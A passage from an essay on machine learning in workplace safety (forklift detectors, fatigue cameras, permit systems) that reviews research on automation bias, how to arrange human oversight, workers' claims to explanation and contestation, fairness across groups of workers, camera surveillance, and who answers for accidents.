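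Something else could have changed between the two periods. For example, the later patients were slightly younger, though the difference in results remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. A Norwegian trial also had a different result. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. Experienced doctors found larger polyps in 28.3% of patients before they used AI and 27.2% after it was removed, a difference that was not statistically significant.

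Pedersen and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Doctors may look less carefully during a period when they often have help, then recover once it is gone. This is only a hypothesis, but it suggests a risk for a warehouse that fits automatic brakes to half of its trucks. Drivers who switch between the two kinds could bring habits from the trucks with automatic brakes to the trucks without them.

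Nobody has measured this on forklifts, and much of the wider concern about fading skills at work is speculative. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to generate 8,356 possible risks from AI agents in office and other computer-based jobs. About 21% involved people losing abilities, mostly in jobs where AI assisted a worker instead of replacing one. On average, 45 workers who rated a sample of the risks found them plausible. Their ratings show that the worry is reasonable, but they are not evidence that workers are losing these abilities.

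### Are a person and an AI system better together?

Even if automation bias is common, people might catch enough of a system's errors to make up for it. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations.

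The result depended heavily on which of the two was better. When people were better than the AI, the combination did 0.46 better than people alone. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 worse than the AI alone. In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, while together they reached 90%. With fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people can tell when to trust the machine only if they are good at the task themselves.

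This is a serious problem for human oversight, because employers usually delegate a decision when they believe the system is better at it. The people they ask to check its decisions are in the same position as those who judged the hotel reviews.

Stronger models have not removed the problem. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, so the average person with AI would beat about 70% of people without it if scores follow a bell curve. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever was better, the person alone or the AI alone. The apparent growth in this gap since 2024 may not be real, because the margins of error overlap.

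The two analyses disagree about whether explanations help. In the 2024 analysis, showing people an explanation made no significant difference, while in the newer set of experiments, people gained more from AI that gave one. People and AI together also did better when they handled different parts of a task. The experiments differed in other ways too, so these comparisons don't prove what caused the improvement. But dividing the work is a plausible remedy. Software could check a permit for missing readings while the supervisor walks to the tank, instead of both judging the same form.

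Average performance is also a poor measure of safety, because needless stops can lower the accuracy of a person and an AI working together even when their caution saves lives. Most of the experiments from 2024 let people accept or reject the AI's answer in either direction. The results are good evidence against giving an overseer that freedom by default, but we can learn much less from them about an overseer who can only add caution.

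### Can an oversight rule make a bad system look acceptable?

Green argues that oversight rules can do harm even when overseers do their best. He says people are generally poor at recognising an algorithm's mistakes, so requiring a person to check it gives little protection. But he argues that the requirement makes the system seem safe enough to adopt, so agencies use algorithms that they would otherwise have to improve or reject. In his view, the requirement also shifts blame from the leaders who chose the system to the staff who operate it.

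As evidence, Green cites police in London, who judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrule algorithms that recommend releasing a defendant before trial, which has led to more people in jail. But staff who screened reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overruled many of their algorithm's errors.

Green also finds a contradiction in the case for oversight. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. There is no reason to use a score that can never change a decision, but if it can, the court's concerns about its errors still apply.

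A warehouse's managers could reason just as badly. They might refuse to buy a driverless truck whose detector misses one person in 20, then accept the same detector on a truck with a driver because "the driver remains in control". That is reasonable if the driver will notice in time most of the people the detector misses. If nobody has checked whether drivers do, the managers are using the phrase to justify buying a truck without knowing whether it is safe enough.

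The best reply to Green is that people and machines often make different mistakes. When a person and a system have a record of doing better together than either does alone (complementarity), Ferrario and colleagues treat that record as evidence that the pair is reliable, because it shows that the two were correcting each other.

Ferrario and colleagues note limits to what such a record proves. A person and a system that both judge poorly can achieve complementarity and still be dangerous together, since complementarity only requires them to do better together than either does alone. An average gain can also hide worse results for one group of workers. If a supervisor improves on the system only by spending an extra hour on every permit, the improvement may not be worth the time. A lack of complementarity does not prove that a system is unreliable either, because nobody can improve on a system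 that never makes mistakes.

Green and Ferrario disagree less than it seems, because Green accepts that better-designed oversight might work. He wants agencies to show that it does before they introduce an algorithm, first in experiments with ordinary people and then with the staff who will use it. They would also have to keep monitoring it in use. An employer could similarly test whether drivers stop for dummies that the detector has been set to ignore. If they usually don't, the employer can't count the driver as a safeguard in the safety case.

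### Four ways to arrange oversight

In theory, the most demanding arrangement is for a person to approve every decision. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), this gives the strongest control but turns into rubber-stamping when there are too many decisions. Suppose an employer receives 10,000 permit requests a year, and its system would wrongly approve 30 dangerous jobs. Staff have 500 hours for checking, or three minutes per request. If they catch a fifth of the system's mistakes in that time, they stop six dangerous jobs and let 24 go ahead.

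The employer could instead send people only the cases the system is least certain about. In the same 500 hours, staff could spend 20 minutes on each of 1,500 doubtful approvals. If those include 20 of the 30 mistakes and staff catch 90% of those 20, they stop 18 dangerous jobs, and 12 go ahead. The Swedish breast-screening trial is some evidence that people can do less checking without missing more. Sánchez reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% and they found more cancers.

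This arrangement fails when the system is confident and wrong. The other ten mistakes never reach a person, and they may have a common cause, such as a missing gas reading that the database stored as zero. An audit of randomly chosen approvals can find them, but slowly. If the system confidently approves about 7,500 jobs a year, checking 300 of them gives only a one-in-three chance of finding any of the ten. An audit therefore does little for workers whose permits are not sampled, but if it finds a missing gas reading, the employer can search for all other permits with the same fault.

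Auditors should judge each case before they see the system's answer. Green cites experiments in which people worked better with algorithms when they made a preliminary decision first. Judging first would also give staff regular practice at assessing permits unaided. Bainbridge suggested that plant operators keep in practice by controlling the process by hand for a short time in each shift or by training on a simulator.

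The remaining design is a one-way override, in which people may stop the work but may not cancel a stop. A forklift driver, for example, can always brake but cannot override the detector when it stops the truck. Green's evidence that people overrule machines badly matters much less here, because a driver who brakes needlessly loses a few seconds, while one who is right to brake may save a life. The one-way override works like the earlier rule of stopping a job if either the supervisor or the system flags it as unsafe, which protects workers best when the two tend to miss different dangers.

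A one-way override doesn't keep the driver alert, however, and somebody still has to restart the truck after a false alarm. The employer could require the driver to look around the load and confirm that the aisle is clear before restarting. If false alarms stop the truck 50 times a shift, drivers will look for a way to disable the detector. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night to keep the operators from switching it to manual. The employer has to keep false alarms rare enough for drivers to tolerate a stop they can't cancel.

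It also matters whether the overseer has a real choice. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked 274 people to watch a simulated delivery drone and, when it got into trouble, choose an action within seven seconds. A simulated AI offered them all six possible actions or only four, two or one, always including the right one if there was one. Cutting the options to four or two did not measurably improve their decisions. People with only one option did better, but they felt less responsible when the drone crashed. All of them could reject every option, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone.

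Faas and colleagues ask whether a person should be involved at all if performance improves only when that person has no meaningful choice left. For a decision that takes a fraction of a second, an employer would often do better to automate the response fully and spend the money on a second safeguard. A person can add more when there is time to act on new information, as when fatigue cameras also alerted the company and a manager could send a replacement driver.

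An inspectorate can't use a one-way override in the same way, because it has a fixed number of inspectors. Each workplace they add to the list pushes another one off. The inspectorate could instead let inspectors choose a fifth of the visits and use the model to choose the rest. Comparing what they find on the two sets of visits would show whether the inspectors know something that is missing from the model, and the inspectorate could adjust the split each year based on the results.

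## What is owed to the workers whose safety is being decided?

A fatigue camera sounds three alarms during a driver's night run, and her employer sends her home without pay. She insists she was wide awake, and nobody at the company can tell her what set off the alarms. The company may have wronged her, even though crashes across its fleet have fallen since it installed the cameras.

People can wrong each other without harming anyone. A manager who secretly reads a worker's medical letters and finds nothing of interest has still wronged the worker. So an employer can wrong a worker even if no other policy would have done less harm. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that decision-makers owe "duties of consideration" to the people they decide about. Using an automated system sometimes violates these duties, and they treat such a violation as a weighty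 reason against opaque systems. A stronger reason, such as preventing deaths, can still outweigh it.

Workers also have more specific claims: to be given reasons, to have a say, to refuse dangerous work and to contest a decision. How much each claim matters depends on what the system decides.

### Reasons that workers can use

The best-known argument for a claim to reasons comes from the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, starts from what she calls "informed self-advocacy". This is people's ability to influence the rules they live under, to plan around those rules, and to hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. In outline:

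1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy within hierarchies that have power over them and that they can't easily avoid.
2. Opaque decisions threaten this interest.
3. Explanations protect it better than the alternatives do.
4. Explanations come at a tolerable cost, meaning that nobody could reasonably reject the requirement to give them.
5. People therefore have a right to explanations.

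One of her examples is a model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to identify poorly performing teachers, partly to decide whom to fire. Teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why, so they could not tell whether the model had made a mistake, and their colleagues did not know what to do differently.

Warehouse workers have had the same problem with rules that need not involve machine learning. In 2024 California fined Amazon nearly $6 million, according to the British workers' safety magazine Hazards. State officials said the company had not told workers at two warehouses about their productivity quotas, so managers disciplined people who did not know why.

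Vredenburgh asks employers for a general description of the rules and the reasons for them, not a trace of the model's calculations. Such a description helped people in Australia, where a welfare algorithm spread yearly income evenly over the year, so many seasonal workers were accused of having claimed benefits while earning too much. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct mistakes without knowing how the software had processed their own case.

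A trucking company could tell drivers that the camera sounds an alarm when their eyes appear closed for 1.5 seconds, and that three alarms end a shift. A driver could then contest an alarm by pointing out that her glasses had been reflecting the dashboard. If the model combines hundreds of facial signs, any such rule will be only roughly true. Vredenburgh accepts rough descriptions in many cases, but when a decision imposes serious harm, she would rule out an opaque procedure that gives people no chance to learn how to comply with it. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) adds that even a reliable, fair and trusted system can leave people unable to tell how to affect its decisions about them.

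Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that a right to an explanation is in most cases unnecessary, impossible to satisfy or not the best way to get people what they need. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but think such cases are too rare to justify a general right.

The driver's case partly supports them. A three-minute alertness test at the depot, with a return to work if she passed, would help her more that night than an explanation of why the camera flagged her. But it would not help her avoid another false alarm the next night. For that she needs to know roughly what triggers the camera, and a driver may work with the same camera 200 nights a year.

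### Consent and a say

Individual consent is a poor basis for most workplace safety systems. A forklift's detector monitors everyone in the aisle, so one packer can't opt out without leaving the aisle. A worker who needs the wages may also agree to almost anything.

Workers as a group can still have a say. Hazards quotes the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, as saying that its main safety convention requires employers to consult workers meaningfully before introducing technology that affects safety. Aude Cefaliello and Jan Popma of the European Trade Union Institute argue that consultation must begin before the employer buys anything, while it can still ask why it wants the system. The International Trade Union Confederation wants workers and their unions involved in deciding how employers introduce and use AI. The Institute for Work & Health's *How to make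 AI healthier and safer for workers* (2026) advises employers to design systems together with the workers affected and to check whether a system will push the pace of work beyond what people can manage.

Workers should be consulted partly because they have useful information. Packers know where they crouch, and crews know which procedures nobody follows. Consulting them is also a matter of fairness, because they bear the consequences of the system's errors. Wherever the threshold for automatically stopping a forklift is set, drivers put up with most of the needless stops and pedestrians suffer most of the failures to stop, while the supplier's engineers experience neither.

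People can't give useful answers to a question they don't understand. Vredenburgh imagines a government agency asking the public whether internet providers should treat all data equally, without explaining why it matters. Asking packers whether they accept a threshold of 0.05 would be just as pointless. Using the figures from the earlier example, an employer could instead ask whether they would accept 80 more needless stops a shift to prevent eight misses, which they could answer without knowing anything about machine learning.

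### Refusing dangerous work

Many countries protect workers who refuse a job because they reasonably believe it is seriously dangerous. To use this protection, a worker has to be able to judge the danger. Workers already rely on instruments to detect some dangers, such as carbon monoxide, which nobody can smell, but software that displays only "safe to enter" gives them nothing to check.

Even without explaining the model, the employer can fix much of this by showing workers the readings behind each approval, the system's test results and its known weaknesses. A packer who learns that the forklift's automatic brake often fails to detect people who crouch has a good reason to refuse to crouch in a busy aisle.

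Workers also need protection when they disagree with the system, even though they will often be wrong. In the earlier example of 10,000 jobs, stopping was better whenever only the supervisor saw a danger, although the supervisor was mistaken in 97% of those cases. An employer that let workers refuse only when they were probably right would therefore ask them to take risks that it should not take itself.

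Australian trucking companies have found a workable rule for fatigue cameras, which gives drivers absolute authority to stop, whatever the camera shows. For *Fatigue/Distraction Detection Technology Use in the Australian Road Freight Transport Sector* (Higginson, Dawson and Sprajcer, 2019), researchers interviewed 79 people at 12 transport companies on behalf of the national heavy vehicle regulator. They had expected some managers to tell tired drivers to keep going because the camera had raised no alarm, but every company gave drivers this authority.

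A calculation shows why this is sensible. Suppose 200 drivers feel exhausted, and 100 of them are unfit to drive. The camera sounds an alarm for 60 of the unfit drivers and 5 of the fit ones. Of the 135 drivers who get no alarm, 40, or about 30%, are unfit. The absence of an alarm lowers the chance that a driver is unfit from 50% to about 30%, which is still far too high to send anyone back onto the road.

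### Which challenges a counterfactual explanation supports

Contestability is an affected person's ability to challenge a decision and have it reconsidered. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) argues that the information people need for this must show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, but doesn't have to prove that the decision was wrong.

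Companies often use counterfactual explanations to tell people how to get a better result next time, such as by gaining another year's experience. Someone who wants to overturn a past decision needs different information, and how much a counterfactual helps them depends on what went wrong.

| What went wrong | A counterfactual at work | How far it helps |
|---|---|---|
| The system used a feature it should not have used | "Had you been a man, the system would have cleared you for this job" | It can be enough to demand a review |
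| The system's usual pattern doesn't fit this person | "Had your eyelids been higher, the camera would have raised no alarm" | It helps a driver who knows she has a drooping eyelid and can show that it doesn't affect her alertness |
| The employer's records or calculations contain an error | "Had you had another year's experience, the system would have cleared you" | It can be true and still not reveal that the system has the wrong date for a training certificate |

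A counterfactual is most useful against discrimination, but one may not be enough. A system might reject a woman from an ethnic minority who would also have been rejected as a white woman or as a man from the same minority, but accepted as a white man. Checking every combination of three yes-or-no features takes seven counterfactuals, and checking every combination of ten takes 1,023.

To find errors in the data, Huang and Grote recommend showing people their records and asking whether the records are correct. This takes less work than generating explanations and is much more likely to reveal an out-of-date certificate.

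An employer that chooses which explanation to give can also pick one that is harmless to itself. Huang and Grote would therefore let people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with help from a case worker who knows the system and the law. At work, a union safety representative could do this job. A representative who had seen 30 drivers' cases might notice that most of the disputed alarms involved thick glasses, a pattern no driver could discover from a single case.

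Answering unlimited questions about a model could reveal private data or allow someone to reconstruct the model, and people could use the answers to cheat. In safety work, cheating can be lethal. For example, a driver who learned which sunglasses prevent alarms could wear them and fall asleep at the wheel without setting one off.

Huang and Grote restrict their analysis to fully automated decisions. When a manager has the final say, a worker also needs to know how the manager used the system's output, and the manager may not be able to explain it either. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers, including bank staff who had to explain loan decisions made by software. They found that when AI directed people's work, those people needed to see and challenge patterns in its decisions over time. For example, three months of rotas might show that scheduling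 software always sends the same crew to work on roofs on hot afternoons, which one afternoon's rota could not show.

A forklift's automatic brake acts within a second, so workers need to be able to challenge its threshold, its training data and the truck's speed before an accident. Contesting the decision afterwards does little for a packer who has already been hit. Workers also need a way to report close calls, and those reports need to lead to a new test.

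### Does the safest system need to give reasons?

A packer in front of a moving forklift needs the truck to stop, and an explanation would not help. One reply to the claims above is therefore that workers' strongest claim is to the safest available protection. Taylor's *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* similarly recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes instead of explanations.

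This reply is convincing for emergency brakes and gas shut-offs, which act too fast for anyone to use an explanation and mainly affect workers by protecting them. If an opaque brake prevents more injuries than any brake people can understand, choosing a less effective one because it is understandable would be a poor way to respect the workers who could be injured. But the employer needs evidence that the opaque brake is safer, and this reply doesn't justify keeping test results secret, because publishing them doesn't make the brake less safe.

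The reply is weaker for the driver whom the company sent home without pay, partly to protect other people on the road. That may be justified, but she is owed a fair procedure as well as safety. A paid rest break and a second test would give her much of what she needs without making the road more dangerous.

Another reply is that workers already rely on guards and interlocks they can't explain. (An interlock stops a machine from running while, for example, its gate is open.) Zerilli and colleagues similarly complain that people demand more transparency from machines than from each other. Few press operators could draw an interlock's circuit, but they know that the press stops when the gate is open, and they can check this at the start of every shift. A learned detector has no rule that simple. The comparison holds for a learned brake only if the employer can tell workers, just as dependably,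 when it works and when it doesn't.

Employers can also give reasons for adopting a system when they can't explain each output. An inspectorate can do the same by publishing what its ranking is meant to predict, which data it uses and how well it did in tests. This is probably enough for the ranking, provided that workers who report a serious danger still get a response, since no single employer or worker is entitled to an inspection ahead of everyone else. It is also enough for most stops by a forklift's brake. It isn't enough for a suspended driver, because even good average accuracy doesn't show whether the camera was wrong about her.

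### When total injuries fall but one group is in more danger

A system can prevent injuries overall while making some workers less safe. The Institute for Work & Health warns that a system trained on limited data may have different results for different groups. A system on a forklift, for example, could be less safe for people who crouch or use wheelchairs.

A hypothetical company has 10,000 warehouse workers, of whom 1,000 are packers who often crouch. Without a detector, forklifts injure 1% of the packers and 1% of the other workers each year. Detector A recognises standing people very well but crouching people poorly. Drivers come to rely on it and watch the aisle less carefully, so the packers are in more danger than before. The makers of detector B trained it on more images of crouching people, which made it slightly worse at recognising everyone else.

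| Policy | Injuries among 9,000 other workers | Injuries among 1,000 packers | Total a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 90 (1.0%) | 10 (1.0%) | 100 |
| Detector A | 36 (0.4%) | 24 (2.4%) | 60 |
| Detector B | 54 (0.6%) | 10 (1.0%) | 64 |

A view that sums harms favours detector A because it leads to the fewest injuries. On this view, an injury to a packer is as bad as an injury to anyone else, and choosing B would mean four more injured people every year.

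On a different view, the company must be able to justify the policy to each person it affects. Vredenburgh takes this test from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon and uses it to argue for a right to explanation. In a simple version, we compare the largest individual complaint against each policy. A packer can object that A gives her a 2.4% risk instead of 1.0% under B, a difference of 1.4 percentage points. Another worker can object that B gives him a 0.6% risk instead of 0.4% under A, a difference of 0.2 points. The packer's complaint is seven times as large, so the company should choose B.

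If B doesn't exist, the packers' complaint against A is still 1.4 points, while the other workers' complaint against having no detector is 0.6 points. The simple version of the test therefore rejects A, even though doing so leaves 40 more people injured each year. Philosophers disagree about whether to compare people's risks beforehand or what actually happens to them. If we compare what actually happens, someone with a crushed foot has the same complaint whichever group she belonged to, which makes it harder to ignore how many such people there are.

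I would not accept 40 more injuries to satisfy the simple test. But employers rarely have to choose between A and nothing. They can slow the trucks near the packing benches, put up a barrier there, or share the packing among all the workers. If all 10,000 workers spent a tenth of their time as packers, each would face a risk of about 0.9 × 0.4% + 0.1 × 2.4% = 0.6% under A. Everyone would be safer than with no detector, and the total would still be 60 injuries. Sharing the work doesn't spread the risk if the detector misses people because they use wheelchairs, so the employer then has to change the detector or the aisle.

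The example also shows a weakness of consulting workers by majority vote. If everyone votes for the policy that makes them safest, A wins by nine to one. The packers need their own representatives, and an employer needs to know the miss rate for each group before asking anyone to agree.

### Whose goal the system serves

Employers can use a safety improvement to protect workers, to make them work faster, or both. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2023) provides some evidence of this from injury records at 141 Amazon warehouses between 2016 and 2020. It found that robots were associated with 40% fewer severe injuries, meaning those that made someone miss work, but 77% more non-severe injuries.

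Whether that is an improvement depends on how common severe and non-severe injuries are and how much worse the severe ones are. If a warehouse without robots had 100 of each, the same warehouse with robots would have 60 severe and 177 non-severe injuries. The total would rise from 200 to 237, but the overall harm would still fall if a severe injury were more than about 1.9 times as bad as a non-severe one. Many people would agree that a broken leg is that much worse than a mild sprain, but a repetitive strain injury can last for years without causing anyone to miss work.

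Burtch and colleagues attribute at least part of the increase to a faster pace of work. During busy periods such as Prime Day, sprains and strains rose more at robotic sites than at others. The researchers also analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon workers, according to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer*. People at robotic sites described the work as less exhausting, but some had to pick items two to three times as fast as people at other sites. Robots did the walking and heavy lifting, while people repeated the same few movements.

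The study used records from only one company, Amazon, which didn't choose at random which warehouses got robots. Those warehouses may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not fully account for. If robotic sites were also quicker to offer injured people light duties, some injuries would have been counted as non-severe instead of severe even though they were just as bad.

Other counts give different results. Amazon says its 2022 data show lower rates of both recordable injuries and lost-time injuries at its robotic sites. A union coalition put the 2019 rate of serious injuries at robotic sites at 7.9 per 100 workers, more than 54% above the rate at other sites, according to OnLabor's *Amazon's Approach to Robotics Is Seriously Injuring Warehouse Workers*. Journalists at Reveal also found higher injury rates at sites with robots. According to Tech Brew's *Injury rates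 were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon's robotic warehouses* (2020), Amazon disputed their definition of a serious injury and said that the time it gives people to recover inflated the figures. Definitions may explain part of the conflict, since a count that treats injuries leading to light duty as serious would include many that Burtch and colleagues call non-severe.

The study examined robotics and pace, not models that decide whether work is safe, so it isn't evidence that learned brakes or fatigue cameras injure people. It does show how an employer could lose the safety benefit of such a system. If a learned brake halves collisions per trip and the warehouse then doubles the number of trips, the company moves twice as many pallets, but just as many people get hurt as before.

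Fatigue cameras could lead to the same trade. The Australian companies that Higginson and colleagues studied wanted the law to give firms that used cameras well more flexibility over working hours. They did not ask to abolish the outer limits on hours, and a camera may detect some dangerous fatigue that occurs within a fixed limit. But a driver who gets a camera and a longer shift may be no safer than one with neither. Workers have good reason to ask for limits on speed, quotas and hours before an employer installs a system, because once it works, the employer will be tempted to use the extra safety margin to get more work from them.

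### What the cameras record and who watches

A fatigue camera analyses a driver's face for the whole shift, but it need not keep all the footage. The systems that Higginson and colleagues describe saved the 4 to 8 seconds before and after each event. Even three events in a ten-hour shift would produce less than a minute of saved video, not counting the events themselves. Most drivers considered continuous recording an unacceptable invasion of privacy. Drivers also liked having people at the supplier check the clips before alerting the company, because this reduced false alarms.

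Many of these drivers worried about surveillance at first, but using the cameras seems to have won them over. They compared an alarm to a friend tapping them on the shoulder. Some used the alarms to learn their own early signs of tiredness, such as rubbing their eyes or jiggling a foot, so they could stop driving sooner.

These conditions were favourable, however, because the companies had volunteered and the regulator had selected them. Nobody measured the drivers' opinions before and after. A survey in *Evaluating Driver Perceptions of Integrated Safety Monitoring Systems for Alcohol Impairment* (2025) also found that people who knew more about monitoring accepted it more readily, but this may be because people who like such technology learn more about it. In another study of truck drivers' fatigue, *I'm Not Right to Drive, but I Drove out the Gate*, no participant raised privacy concerns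 about electronic monitors. They may have had none, or other problems may have mattered more to them.

American drivers are far less enthusiastic. For a 2023 study, the American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI), a trucking industry research body, asked 650 drivers who had cameras facing them to rate the cameras from 0 to 10. The average was 2.24, according to Bulk Transporter's *ATRI identifies ways carriers can improve driver-facing camera approval*. Women rated the protection of their privacy 34% lower than men did. Several women said that employees who reviewed the footage had spied on them, commented on their appearance or sexually harassed them. Experience with the cameras doesn't make drivers like them if they can't trust the people watching.

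ATRI reports that drivers' approval was 87% higher when companies used the footage for specific measures to prevent accidents, though 87% above 2.24 would still be only about 4.2 out of 10. Legal and insurance experts told ATRI that footage, when available, cleared the driver in 52% of insurance claims and 49% of court cases, according to Transport Topics' *Inward-Facing Cameras Rate Low With Drivers*.

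Drivers mostly proposed ways to gain more control over the cameras and footage. Heavy Duty Trucking reports that they wanted clear agreements on who could watch which footage and when, and that some suggested binding contracts or outside auditors. They were most willing to give access to safety directors and least willing to give it to executives and dispatchers. According to FleetOwner, many drivers described managers questioning them about off-duty footage, and drivers asked for cameras to be off whenever the truck was parked.

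Unions have similar concerns about what happens to safety data. Hazards describes cameras and a phone app that Amazon introduced for delivery drivers in the name of safety. The system reported drivers' behaviour to managers, so drivers could lose bonuses or be disciplined, and its spoken reprimands distracted them at the wheel. The British union Unite wants protection against AI surveillance and against algorithms that discriminate in disciplinary decisions. The ILO adds that a device can detect fatigue without reducing the excessive hours that cause it.

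Employers and unions could settle much of this in writing before any cameras are installed. An agreement could limit recording to short clips, let drivers see their own footage and keep the clips from the people who set bonuses. Banning all disciplinary use would go too far, because a driver who repeatedly watches films at the wheel endangers everyone else on the road. But if one fatigue alarm can cost a driver a week's pay, drivers will cover the lens or buy darker glasses, and the camera will no longer detect when they are tired.

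## Who answers for a wrong decision, and what does the law require?

A forklift's detector fails to recognise a packer crouching beside a stack of boxes. The driver brakes too late, and the forklift crushes the packer's foot. The packer wants to know who is to blame, who will pay, and whether anybody broke the law. These questions can have different answers. A company may have to pay for an injury that none of its staff could have prevented, and a manager can deserve blame for taking a risk that no law forbids.

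### Can an injury be nobody's fault?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The Responsibility Gap*, argued that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody is fairly to blame. In outline:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can know how it will behave and have enough control over it.
2. A learning machine acts on patterns from its data, which its makers did not write and can't fully predict.
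3. The people who operate it can't predict its behaviour either, or step in every time.
4. When such a machine causes harm, there may therefore be nobody whom it is fair to hold responsible.

Matthias called this a responsibility gap. He thought society would have to either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility don't cover them.

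Robert Sparrow (2007) applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots*. Suppose such a weapon kills soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers are hard to blame if they warned the army that it could choose the wrong target, and the commander who sent it out did not choose that target. Blaming the machine makes no sense, because nobody can punish something that can't suffer. Sparrow believed that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and concluded that using these weapons would be wrong.

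That conclusion doesn't transfer easily to a warehouse. If a machine-learning braking system halves the number of people injured by trucks, banning it so that someone can be blamed for every injury would leave the packers worse off. But a packer whose foot is crushed can still reasonably ask whether somebody should have acted differently.

### Blame for choosing to use the system

One reply to Matthias is that people can be blamed for deciding to use a system they knew to be unpredictable. A haulage company that sends out lorries with worn tyres can't predict which one will crash, but it knows worn tyres cause crashes. Likewise, an employer can't foresee which packer a detector will miss, but it can find out roughly how often the detector misses people. In the earlier warehouse with 20 trucks, tests could not rule out four collisions a year. A manager who had seen that figure and ran the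 trucks at full speed past the packing benches could not claim a collision was unforeseeable.

This reply shifts the question from the moment of the accident to earlier decisions. Several people made such decisions in the forklift case.

| Person | What this person could know or control | What could deserve blame |
|---|---|---|
| Developer at the supplier | The training images, the tests and the default threshold | Leaving out people who crouch, or hiding this weakness from buyers |
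| Manager who bought the trucks | The layout of the aisles, the trucks' speed and the supplier's test results | Never asking how well the detector recognises people who crouch |
| Driver | The truck's speed, and about a second in which to brake | Looking at a phone, but not being half a second slow |

Suppose instead that everyone was careful. The supplier tested the detector on people in every posture it could think of, the employer slowed the trucks near the benches, and the detector missed the packer because of an unusual pattern on his jacket. Nobody would be to blame. But the same can happen when a steel hook breaks because of a flaw no inspection could have found, and few people think this creates a special moral problem. Matthias's argument is stronger for a machine that keeps learning while in use, because its behaviour can move away from what its makers tested, although somebody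 still decided to let it keep learning.

A more common difficulty is that many people each contribute a little. The supplier set a default threshold, the buyer left it unchanged, a supervisor moved the packing benches closer to the aisle, and a technician installed an update without a new test. Each may have made a small mistake that would have been harmless on its own. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. It long predates machine learning, but opacity makes it worse because investigators may be unable to work out how much each mistake contributed.

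### Deciding in advance who will answer

A different reply is that organisations can assign responsibility before anything goes wrong. In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens (2015) suggest that a person of high enough rank could agree in advance to take responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon does. The agreement would hold even if nobody could trace a particular death to that person's actions.

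Before the trucks start work in the warehouse, the operations director could sign a statement accepting responsibility for any collision the detector fails to prevent. The packer would then know who has to explain the accident and arrange compensation, and the director would have a strong reason to read the test results before signing.

Signing doesn't make somebody guilty, however. If the director did everything a careful person would have done, it is still unfair to blame her for the jacket. But she can take on a duty to answer for the accident, which means investigating it, explaining it to the packer and putting things right. This is valuable only if she also has the power to slow the trucks or take them out of service. If the company asks a junior safety officer to sign instead, it gives him responsibility for a decision somebody else made.

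### Why the driver may get the blame

In practice, people may assign blame too quickly. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, blame often falls on a human operator who had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In Elish's analogy, the operator can absorb the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

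One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots, suddenly in control, stalled the plane. They made serious mistakes, but they had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, partly because the autopilot normally did it. Accounts that stop at "pilot error" leave this out.

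The aftermath of the 2018 Uber crash in Arizona fits the pattern too. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had disabled the car's original automatic brake. In 2020 they charged the test driver with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame, because federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. The investigators also criticised Uber for supervising its test drivers poorly and doing too little to counter the inattention that automation encourages.

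After a forklift accident, the easiest facts to establish are often about the driver. If the driver hit somebody after waiting half a second for the automatic brake, as in the earlier example, an investigator can truthfully report that braking immediately would have prevented the accident. But the employer chose the brake, and a brake that almost always works encourages drivers to wait for it. If the truck doesn't record the detector's output, the driver may also be unable to prove that the detector failed.

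Ståhl and Romani therefore want responsibility to stay with the people who design, make and deploy new technology. That is a good starting point for most accidents, though it shouldn't excuse a driver who was watching a film. An investigator needs the detector's records as well as the driver's to tell the two cases apart.

### Whom workers blame for errors in safety documents

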